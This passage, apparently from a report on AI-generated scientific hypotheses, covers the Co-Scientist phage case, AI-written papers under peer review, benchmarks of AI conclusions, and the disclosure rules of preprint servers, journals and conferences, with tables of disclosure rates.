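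Penadés himself thinks the facts needed to find the answer were already available. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with both scientists, he says phage biologists had known for years that the tail determines which bacteria a phage infects. Researchers had also mixed capsids and tails from defective phages in the laboratory and obtained working particles. His group missed the answer because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is already complete.

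A method from *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) helps separate the two sides. Annotators compare an AI system's idea with the 20 most similar earlier papers. They first judge whether any paper already does substantially what the idea proposes. If none does, they judge whether a paper clearly establishes any single contribution of the idea. For the phage hypothesis and the 2023 paper, the answer is probably no to the first question and yes to the second. Both "it was already published" and "it was new" can therefore be defended, depending on which question is meant.

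Nobody outside Google can inspect all of Gemini's training data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) cites earlier work for the argument that no one can distinguish reasoning from memory when training data is hidden. The patent makes it unlikely that the model had seen the full answer. Penadés and Costa also gave the same material to other AI systems, and none produced the answer, so getting to it from the published pieces was apparently not trivial.

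The hypothesis was also much less detailed than the discovery. Penadés says it gave only the final picture, without explaining how or when capsids and tails meet, and lacked many of the new concepts in his paper. When the researchers asked how such particles could form, he says, "the reply was crap". Co-Scientist did point to the two proteins that control which tail fits. It also suggested that cf-PICIs might move by direct contact between bacteria, which the laboratory has begun to test. That last idea is ordinary AI-generated speculation and would be labeled "proposed".

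One match isn't enough to estimate a success rate, especially since the researchers chose the question because they could check the answer. They had first asked Co-Scientist an unsolved question, how bacteria begin to pass DNA to one another by contact, but realized that testing its answers would take months. Penadés calls the phage problem "the perfect system to test" because everything needed was already known. In Horizons, the computer scientist Maria Liakata cautions that Google's study is closer to a showcase than a full technical account, and that scientists could hardly replicate it without Google.

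### How later papers told the story

Some retellings already omit the order of events. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* reports that Co-Scientist generated the hypothesis about phage tails, "which was experimentally validated", and presents this as an example of end-to-end discovery. A later version, *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, drops "end-to-end" there but keeps the rest. A reader would assume that the AI system had the idea first and a laboratory then tested it.

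This mistake does no harm to microbiology, because the mechanism is well supported regardless of who proposed it first. But it misleads readers about Co-Scientist by presenting a successful reconstruction as a successful prediction. A label dating both the experiment and the AI hypothesis would have prevented the mistake.

Google's own paper is also unclear about the order. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) explains in the text that the phage experiments came first. But according to the caption of the main figure, all of the system's hypotheses "were subsequently verified" in independent laboratory experiments. The caption is also wrong about the paper's drug tests, in which several candidates failed.

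Those tests are better evidence of accuracy than the phage story, because nobody knew the results beforehand. For acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, experts chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three slowed the growth of leukemia cells in the laboratory. All three already had some supporting evidence, and one, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients with relapsed disease. The team then asked the system for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer and tested three. One of them, KIRA6, worked. For liver scarring, two of three drug approaches helped in miniature livers grown from human cells. In total, six of the 11 tests succeeded, after experts had picked the most promising candidates.

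Reporting only that KIRA6 "worked" can hide large differences in how sensitive cell lines were to it. The table gives the dose that halved growth, in nanomoles per liter, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell line.

| Cell line | Dose of KIRA6 that halved growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
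| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. However, the control cells were about five times more sensitive than HL-60 and almost ten times more sensitive than MOLM-13, so a dose that harmed either of those leukemia lines would harm the control cells more. A label for this hypothesis should read "supported in one of four leukemia cell lines, weakly in a second". Even that result is little evidence of how patients would respond, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge.

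*Eye on AI* (2026), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, gave the first round's success rate as 3 out of 5 tested drugs. That figure is as short as "verified" and also shows that some candidates failed. Robin, an earlier system from the developers of Kosmos, proposed two drug candidates for an eye disease. *Quo Vadis?* is similarly careful in reporting that both had encouraging results "in vitro", meaning outside the body.

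Google DeepMind began offering Co-Scientist to individual researchers in May 2026. It noted in the announcement that the tool does not replace scientific or clinical expertise (Google DeepMind, 2026). When a researcher copies a hypothesis from the tool into a paper, that note is not copied with it.

### AI papers under review

Some systems also write the paper. King describes The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, as automating research from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. In 2025 Sakana submitted three manuscripts from a newer version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

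One of the three manuscripts received review scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Its hypothesis was that an extra penalty during training would help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, but the penalty didn't help in its experiments. Sakana had agreed with the organizers in advance to withdraw the manuscript before publication, because the field had not yet decided how to treat AI-generated papers, and it did so. In its own check, Sakana found citation errors, including a wrong attribution for a famous type of neural network.

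The workshop was a favorable setting, since it invited reports of ideas that failed and accepted a much larger share of papers than the main conference. Sakana's staff had also chosen which three manuscripts to submit. A general warning like the one the reviewers received can make people more suspicious of every paper, as it seems to have done for readers who had to guess who wrote an abstract, but it can't help them decide how to treat a particular paper. The agreed withdrawal kept out of the record a hypothesis that the system had tested and found unsupported.

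Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as first author. It received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Authors had to fill out a form rating AI involvement separately for the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing, on a four-level scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. The form also included a question about the limitations of AI they had noticed.

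Separate ratings improve on a line like "we used a language model to improve the text" because they distinguish a scientist who had an idea and let a model write it up from one who took the idea from a model. But the form relies on self-reporting, and a rating of "almost entirely AI" for the hypothesis applies to the whole paper, which may contain several hypotheses. The rating also doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis survived its test.

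Detailed statements about AI use have begun to appear in ordinary preprints as well. *Contribution of chromosome-naïve transposon-seeded network of DNA templates to intracellular pools* (2026), a single-author preprint, names the two models used, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, and says that the analyses were the author's own idea and the models carried them out. It also says that the models' results agreed more than 99.5% of the time. This helps readers judge the calculations, but two models that agree on a number can both be wrong about what it means.

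### Authors judge AI hypotheses about their own papers

Laboratories have tested only a few dozen hypotheses from these systems. To get a larger sample, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about problems from their own preprints. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract the scientific puzzle behind each one, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses for each puzzle. Each participating author rated five of them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. After careless responses were removed, there were 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

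Models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect was absent, as in "protein X has no effect on disease Y". Human authors did so in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper's own hypothesis was of this kind, no model proposed one. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from a literature that already favors positive findings. If fewer people look for absent effects, there will be fewer negative results to publish, and the shortage that Nissen and colleagues warned about will get worse. But hypotheses of this kind were always too rare to be the main source of negative results, most of which come from positive hypotheses that fail when tested.

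The ratings measure opinion. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable, more feasible and less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. These ratings may be accurate, since the scientists had often tested their own ideas and knew the results. But a scientist with a wrong theory would also rate an AI system highly for agreeing with it. Frequently cited scientists rated the quality of the AI hypotheses about the same as others did, but were less willing to pursue them.

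AI systems were poor substitutes for these experts. When Bao and colleagues had models rate the same hypotheses, no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any measure. The models gave nearly everything an upper-middle score, while the experts gave weak ideas low scores. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale for Gemini 2.5 Flash). A database that used such a model to label hypotheses by "plausibility" would therefore give almost all of them similar labels and favor the AI-generated ones. A small model that the team trained on the experts' preferences did better, but it predicts which hypotheses scientists like, and that is only loosely related to which are true.

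Princeton University's *SciConBench* compares AI agents' conclusions with a firmer standard, the experts' conclusions in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of the evidence on medical treatments. The agents search the literature and write a conclusion for each of more than 9,000 questions from these reviews. Software splits the agent's and the experts' conclusions into single facts and compares them. The agents work in a "clean room" that blocks the review and any page that reveals its answer. This addresses one of the doubts about the phage hypothesis, because an agent can't look up the answer. New questions every month also reduce the chance that a model memorized the answers in training.

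The best agent in the benchmark's first paper had an F1 score of 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of the agent's facts that match the experts' with the share of the experts' facts that the agent included. An agent with 40% on the first and 29% on the second would score about 0.34. A true fact that the reviewers left out also lowers the score, so F1 doesn't measure how much of what the agent wrote was false. More worrying for readers, a high proportion of the AI-written conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Cochrane reviews often conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide, and an agent that gives a firm answer instead presents an unsettled claim as settled.

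### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

In theoretical physics, a hypothesis may be an equation and an argument for it, with no laboratory test to wait for. Late in 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* and announced that its main idea had come from GPT-5. He explained in a companion paper that one copy of a model had proposed steps, other copies had checked them, and he had checked the result himself.

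The paper examines whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear, meaning that the law governing how a system changes would depend on the system's own state. Such a law must be consistent with relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two distant events came first. GPT-5 suggested using a formulation by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, which allows a physicist to advance time at one point in space before another. If two points are too far apart for light to pass between them, advancing them in either order must give the same final state.

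In ordinary quantum mechanics, this holds if the energy operators at the two points commute, which means that the order in which they act makes no difference:

[H(x), H(y)] = 0

In a nonlinear theory, H(x) also depends on the state, and advancing time at y changes the state. The condition therefore gains extra terms, which measure how much a change at one point alters the law at the other. The paper derives these terms and argues that nonlinear theories generally violate the condition.

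The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on modifications of quantum theory, criticized the paper in an essay on "science slop". He argued that the condition does not do what the paper claims. Physicists have known since around 1990 that many nonlinear theories would allow faster-than-light signals between entangled particles, so a specialist would want to know what a new test adds and which theories it rules out. Hsu had been open about the risks, comparing AI models to a brilliant but unreliable collaborator whose work needs expert checking.

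Hsu's label was about as clear as a provenance label can be, and it probably drew more scrutiny to the paper. It couldn't settle the disagreement over whether a correct-looking calculation answers the right question. The models checked the steps for algebra mistakes, and a derivation can pass that check and still test the wrong thing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can do all the checking of a proof's steps. A proof assistant such as Lean requires every step to be in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Once Lean accepts the proof, the conjecture is a theorem, and its claim status changes from "proposed" to "proved" without anyone having to trust the author, whether that is a professor or a language model.

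In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved number 728 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a proof in Lean. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! without a remainder, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. If a = 3, b = 4 and n = 6, the first product is 144 and the second is 720, or five times 144, and a + b exceeds n by 1. The question is whether this excess can be larger than any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n for infinitely many values of n, and the proof shows that it can.

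A mathematician who wants to rely on the theorem can run Lean on the proof, whereas a biologist who wants to rely on Kosmos's claim about SOD2 and miR-222 has to judge the data, the method and the rival explanations, and may still need to wait for an experiment. The AI system's role in finding the proof may matter for credit, especially as the argument resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

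Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what Erdős meant. If b is allowed to equal n, both products become a! × n!, so the first always divides the second and the problem is trivial. The interesting version requires a and b to be well below n. Lean would also accept a proof of the trivial version, and only someone who read the statement would notice. That takes a few minutes, because the statement is a few lines long and nobody has to read the proof.

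## Disclosure rules and what authors disclose

No program can check a proposed link between a protein and a disease the way Lean checks a proof. Readers depend on authors to tell them that an AI system proposed the link, and what authors disclose depends partly on the rules of the preprint servers, journals and conferences where they publish.

### arXiv's filters and its one-year ban

arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science, lets authors use AI as long as they disclose it. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it added four restrictions, which Gault (2026) lists in an article for 404 Media. All four are filters or penalties, and none concerns what a disclosure should contain.

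Since October 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science surveys and position papers only after peer review. The term "position paper" labels a paper as an argument for a view, much as the title of *Medical Hypotheses* labeled its articles as hypotheses. arXiv now rejects unreviewed speculation labeled as a position paper, but can still accept the same idea in the discussion section of a research paper.

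In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an existing author. Until then, an academic email address had been enough. In October, it limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors was taking up far too much of the moderators' time.

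A limit of two papers a month per author suits that problem. If 100 people each submit ten weak papers a month, it cuts 1,000 submissions to 200. It does much less against a paper mill that can spread 1,000 papers over 500 names, and it doesn't restrict how many untested mechanisms an author puts into those two papers.

arXiv's one-year ban, announced in May 2026, is mainly a way to hold authors responsible. The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, quotes its principle that AI output in a paper is "the responsibility of the author(s)". The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model wrote. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), are invented references and comments the model left in the text, such as a note telling the author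 to fill in the real numbers from the experiments.

Dietterich announced that after a ban, authors would have to get their papers through peer review before posting them. The penalty seems milder in practice. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv requires this only in some cases, and typically drops the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. Co-authors share the responsibility, provided they agreed to be authors.

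Reese Richardson, whose team studied the editors of *PLOS ONE*, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban at scale. Thousands of submissions a year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they punish only a few of the authors they catch, the rest have little reason to change. AI-generated speculation mostly escapes the ban because a reworded idea leaves no incontrovertible evidence.

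### Biology servers, journals and conferences

openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) sets out eight principles for the main preprint servers in biology and medicine, which have not yet had a flood of submissions like arXiv's. Authors must be verifiable human beings affiliated with an organization that can deal with allegations of misconduct. Staff may decline a paper if the authors have evidently not reviewed AI-generated material, and authors can appeal. None of the principles requires authors to disclose AI use. One has "provenance" in its heading, but it is about licenses for people and companies that mine the preprints for text.

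Another principle comes closer to covering hypotheses than any of arXiv's restrictions. It requires authors to have "intellectual input into the interpretation" of their work, and staff treat an entirely AI-generated discussion section as a warning sign. Most proposed mechanisms appear in discussion sections. But a biologist who takes one mechanism from a chatbot and writes the rest of the discussion herself satisfies the principle without telling readers where the mechanism came from.

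Leading journals and editorial bodies mostly agree that authors should disclose AI use, that an AI system can't be an author, and that humans are responsible for the result. Under the ICMJE rules for medical journals, authors should also label new hypotheses clearly, whoever proposed them. An author could follow both the disclosure and labeling rules by calling a mechanism a hypothesis in the discussion and mentioning a chatbot in the acknowledgments, without revealing that the mechanism came from the chatbot.

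The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, has made it riskier for authors not to disclose AI use. Its 2025 retraction guidelines put undisclosed AI use in the same category as identity theft and fictitious authorship, according to *The Next Integrity Crisis Will Be Ambiguity in Chain of Custody*, a post by Enago, a company that provides services to authors. That seems harsh for an author who forgot to mention that a model fixed some grammar. It is easier to defend when an author presents a model's hypothesis as her own, though that is also much harder to detect.

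Some journals are moving away from requiring disclosure. Turner (2026) reports in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require one, although authors should still describe any AI they used to conduct the research in the methods section. Leung (2026), writing for a publisher that favors disclosure, also recommends the methods section in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*. That section is an awkward place to disclose AI-generated speculation, because researchers use it to describe how they tested a hypothesis and don't usually explain how they thought of it.

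Computer science conferences get most of their AI disclosure rules from a few professional societies. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences, and 29 of the 35 borrowed closely from a society's policy. Twenty-one used the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which offers authors a sample sentence to adapt. The sentence mentions text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations, but not ideas. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the ACM's criteria for authors, who must be identifiable humans and have made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work. An author who designed the experiments could meet that standard without proposing the hypothesis.

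The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is an exception, because its guidelines make disclosure depend on whether the AI produced new text or new ideas. None of the four main societies specifies what details a disclosure should contain. Each society has made one to four minor revisions to its policy since early 2023, although AI systems have changed greatly in that time.

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes its new rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions will be public with the authors' names on them, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The video could reveal more about an author's responsibility for the work than a signed statement does, because an author who took an argument from a model without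 understanding it will probably struggle to explain it.

| Rule | What it does | How far it covers hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's general policy | Labels: authors disclose AI use | Doesn't single them out |
| arXiv's review requirement for computer science surveys and position papers | Filters | Keeps out one genre that often contains them |
| arXiv's one-year ban | Assigns responsibility and filters | Only if the authors left obvious traces of unchecked AI output |
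| arXiv's monthly limit | Filters | Not at all |
| openRxiv's principles | Assign responsibility and filter | Indirectly, through "interpretation" |
| ICMJE's rulebook | Labels and assigns responsibility | Authors must label new hypotheses, whatever their origin |
| COPE's retraction guidelines | Penalize a missing label | As part of any undisclosed AI use |
| ACM's policy | Labels and assigns responsibility | The sample sentence leaves them out |
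| ACL's guidelines | Label | Through new ideas |
| STOC's rules for 2027 | Filter and assign responsibility | An author has to explain the work on video |

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two duties that could apply to scientific text. Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic text in a way that software can detect, unless the system only helps with standard editing. Anyone who uses AI in their work to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This second duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

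Nearly every journal article falls under that exception because it has named authors, an editor and usually reviewers. A medical preprint that nobody read before posting might not. The Act also exempts AI systems developed only for scientific research, and their output. This exemption could cover some of the systems that generate the most hypotheses. The machine-readable mark would be attached to the model's text, so a biologist who puts the idea into her own words would unintentionally remove it.

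### What computer scientists expect and what they disclose

In a survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, computer scientists rated the need for disclosure from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average over all tasks was 2.95. Proposing new hypotheses averaged 3.54, the third-highest rating, while finding relevant literature averaged 2.46. Idea generation as a whole averaged 2.86, slightly below the average for all tasks.

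Discovering research topics or gaps was a separate task, rated below the middle of the list, but the same chatbot conversation could count as either task. If a biologist asks a chatbot what nobody has studied about disease Y and it answers "whether protein X drives it", she has both found a gap and received a hypothesis.

For idea generation, close human supervision lowered the median rating by one point, but leaving most of the work to the AI raised it by only half a point. The raters seem to feel that close supervision makes an idea the author's own. That is a reasonable view about credit, but supervising a model while it proposes a mechanism doesn't test the mechanism.

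For the other half of the study, Mohapatra and Pruthi used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract disclosure statements from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The model found 13,867 statements, from 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers, and then sorted the statements by task. It scored 90.6% on 100 statements that people had also sorted, which is accurate enough for common tasks but less reliable for rare ones.

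| Task | Rated need for disclosure (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic datasets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Mohapatra and Pruthi describe this as a disconnect between expectations and practice, but they acknowledge that authors may disclose editing more often because they use AI for it more often. The table would look similar even if every author were honest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 authors edited their papers with AI and 30 of them also took a hypothesis from it. If they all disclosed everything, 100% of the statements would mention editing and 3% would mention hypotheses. The disconnect may be real, but measuring concealment would require knowing what the authors actually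 did.

Some disclosure statements are clearly worthless. One appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, which Mohapatra and Pruthi found had no authors in common. The detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-written. According to the statement, the model was "not involved in the ideation, research methodology, or experimental design". All 95 papers therefore contain an explicit statement that no AI system proposed their hypotheses, but readers have no reason to believe that any of the authors had thought about that claim.

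The copied statement also includes everything the survey respondents wanted in a disclosure, so a journal that scored disclosures for completeness would give it the highest score. For example, it includes a promise to take responsibility, which 71% of respondents expected but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements contained.

Almost half of the ICLR statements list tasks that the authors did not use AI for, which respondents considered the least necessary detail. For AI-generated speculation, this detail may be among the most useful. If a statement mentions only editing, a reader can't tell whether the author came up with the hypothesis or left out the AI system that proposed it. An explicit denial makes the author's claim clear, and a false denial is a lie, whereas an omission might be an oversight.

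Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that venues make disclosure mandatory for tasks rated at least 3.5, which would include hypotheses by a margin of 0.04. They encourage venues to repeat the survey, and a slightly different group of respondents could easily move hypotheses to the "recommended" list. Even the average over all tasks has a confidence interval of 2.78 to 3.13, and the respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks and mailing lists. It might be better to choose the mandatory tasks by how badly undisclosed use could mislead a reader than by respondents' average opinion.

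### Why the counts range from 0.1% to about half

Estimates of how many authors disclose AI use vary widely. The lowest, 0.1%, comes from Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, they examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 explicitly disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules on the subject. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that this was part of a larger analysis of 5.2 million papers, which found AI use growing rapidly in every discipline, especially physics.

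Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?", that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Two other counts of mathematics preprints make this figure plausible. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new arXiv preprint in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. Of the 152 papers, 61 (40%) disclosed some AI use and another six stated that the authors had used none.

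Most other counts fall in between. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters on submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ medical journals. Enago describes an analysis of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to American Association for Cancer Research journals.

| Papers | Date | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | Published text | 0.1% |
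| The same, latest quarter only | Early 2025 | Published text | 0.43% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals | Reported in January 2026 | Submission | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Submissions to cancer journals | Six months of 2024 | Direct question at submission | 9% |
| Papers accepted by EMNLP | 2025 | Paper or checklist | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | Paper | 64% |
| Mathematics preprints | April 2026 | Preprint | 4% |
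| Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | Preprint | 25% |
| Preprints in two areas of mathematics | September 2026 | Preprint | 40% |
| New mathematics papers | November 2026 | Paper | About half |

A disclosure rate of one half is 500 times a rate of 0.1%, and the table lets us roughly break down that factor. The rate is about four times as high in the last quarter of He and Bu's period as in the whole period. It is about 21 times higher again in the cancer journals, which asked authors directly, and between five and six times higher again in mathematics in late 2026. Each step mixes several causes, but asking authors directly seems to matter at least as much as the field.

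Differences in how much authors used AI can't explain all of that middle step. In He and Bu's study, about one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. At the cancer journals, a detector flagged 36% of abstracts and 9% of authors disclosed, or one for every four. Detectors make mistakes, and some authors who disclosed may not have been flagged. Still, a tenfold difference in the ratio suggests that many authors will disclose AI use only if a form asks them. Their answers may also stay with the journal and never reach readers.

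The date matters a lot within a single field, as Abrishami's share for mathematics rose sixfold in four months. The papers in He and Bu's study came out before most of this growth, so the 0.1% should not be quoted as describing authors in late 2026.

The studies also count different things. He and Bu looked for disclosures of writing tools, which are also the focus of many of the journal policies they reviewed. De Bie found 61 mathematics papers that disclosed AI use. In 53 of them, AI was used for the mathematics itself, and in the other eight it was used only for language, typesetting or figures. Abrishami's figure for a *substantial* research contribution is much lower, at 6% of all preprints in August. De Bie's category would include a paper whose author asked a model to check one lemma, which may account for much of the difference.

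Mathematicians may also find it easier to admit what the AI did, since readers can check a proof regardless of who found it. A biologist who admits that a model proposed her mechanism gives readers a reason to doubt a claim they can't check. Mathematicians also face more pressure to disclose. In the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI, thousands of them ask researchers to disclose their tools, prompts and methods (Leiden University, 2026). Still, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*.

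None of these studies counts how many papers contain a hypothesis that an AI system proposed. In De Bie's correspondence, one author said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. A provenance label should record that kind of contribution, but in a count of disclosures it would look the same as a request to check an integral.

### The case for mandatory, detailed disclosure

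In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the program committee of SODA 2027, a top algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. If his pile grew in proportion to the total, it had about 14 more papers than expected, so the AI-heavy papers could account for nearly all of the increase.

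Six of the 12 were so bad that he didn't need to send them to other reviewers. The rest were harder to recognize. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's reviewers don't have to read past the tenth page, so an author can concentrate on the first ten.

SODA already had a disclosure rule. Kretschmer says the rule was vague and had many gaps, and that authors who broke it rarely faced consequences. Few authors who tried to comply gave enough detail to be useful. He therefore wants disclosure to become a serious part of research, but doesn't expect it to solve every problem.

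His experience could just as well support the opposite conclusion, since dishonest authors who ignored the rule at SODA will probably also ignore one with more clauses. But one group of authors admitted in their reply to the reviewers that language models had generated the whole submission and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees, and they planned to train their model on the reviews. They did eventually tell the truth, so a specific question on the submission form might have led them to disclose this before anyone reviewed the paper. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the higher disclosure rate at the cancer journals.

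Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use one must therefore supervise it, disclose accurately what it contributed, and answer questions about the work. The duty to answer questions depends on the disclosure, because readers who don't know that an agent proposed a mechanism have no reason to ask how many others it proposed and why the scientists chose that one.

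De Bie used his survey partly to persuade authors to disclose. He emailed authors individually about all 152 papers, thanking those who had included an AI statement and asking the others to add one. By October he had received 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add a statement in their next revision. Perhaps many authors had just not thought of it, in which case a reminder on the upload page would be an easy improvement. But authors who reply to such an email are probably more willing than most to add a statement. Springer, a large publisher, told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of 2026.

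De Bie recommends that authors name the models and state which parts of the paper they helped with, down to the theorem or lemma, and whether the models explored, proved or reviewed. Guo (2026), also a mathematician, wants authors to describe what the tools did but leave product names out of the public statement (*Evaluating mathematical merit*). For speculation, the product name is worth keeping because some systems may have better track records than others. Guo's examples of what tools do, such as searching for counterexamples and repairing proofs, don't include suggesting a conjecture. He lists choosing the problem and making the decisive observation among the human contributions that deserve credit, and an author who gets either from a model would need a way to disclose it.

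### Burden, stigma and enforcement

Turner argues against mandatory disclosure, although he requires it from his own students. He thinks a disclosure doesn't help an editor, who still has to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Humans also cite the wrong papers and choose the wrong settings for their models. This is the argument from Reichenbach again, and it works best for claims that the paper tests. A reviewer can check a result against the data, but the paper contains nothing that would let them check an untested mechanism in the discussion section.

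Turner also thinks enforcement is impossible, since a detector can't trace an argument to an AI if the author has written it up herself. Dishonest authors can then leave the disclosure box empty, so only honest ones have to explain themselves. But journals also rely on conflict-of-interest statements they can't verify, partly because a false statement gives them clear grounds to act if the truth comes out.

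The burden depends on how much a rule requires authors to disclose. Turner describes a gradual range of AI uses, from fixing a typo, which nobody would want to declare, through correcting grammar, shortening and reorganizing, to using an argument the model suggested. People will disagree about where to draw the line, and he expects most writing to involve some AI before long, so a yes-or-no answer will tell readers very little. Enago similarly complains that one checkbox covers everything from polishing a sentence to drafting the methods.

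Turner's sequence is a good argument against asking whether the authors used AI. It is a weaker argument against asking whether an AI system proposed any of the hypotheses, because the sequence is mostly about wording, and a model can correct all of a paper's punctuation without helping to propose its mechanism. Some cases would still be unclear, such as an idea that an author and a model developed together over several weeks.

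Authors are also reluctant to disclose AI use because they fear how colleagues will judge them. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper. Experiments have found that people who disclose AI use lose some trust. Denying AI use may not help either, since Turner expects reviewers to suspect that authors who deny it are lying. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that an author who discloses using AI for translation may reveal that English is not her first language, and suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers.

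The post from Washington University in St. Louis proposes two separate statements to reduce the stigma. Everyone who used AI would include a plain acknowledgment, and only authors who received a real intellectual contribution from it would add a sentence describing that contribution. The majority, who used AI only to edit their text, would then not seem to be admitting to more. But the added sentence would also stand out more, so the few authors who need it would bear more of the penalty.

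On hypotheses, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kretschmer wants detailed disclosure, and Turner agrees that AI used to conduct research belongs in the methods section. A journal could ask on its submission form which hypotheses an AI system proposed and which system it was. Most authors could answer in a minute, and the journal could print the answer next to the hypothesis. It would still have to trust the author's answer, because the only proof is usually a chat log in the author's account.

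## Proposed formats for recording where a claim came from

If a journal prints "an AI system proposed this" next to a hypothesis, that label doesn't carry over when somebody cites the hypothesis elsewhere. Several proposals would store the same information in a form that databases and other software can pass on. They attach it to the contributor, the whole paper or the individual claim.

### An identifier for AI systems

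Many researchers have an ORCID iD, a 16-digit identifier that links them to their publications. ORCID registers only people, so an AI system that writes papers can look like one more researcher in a database. In an experiment called Project Rachel, an AI identity published more than a dozen papers and was cited, and a journal editor invited it to review a manuscript.

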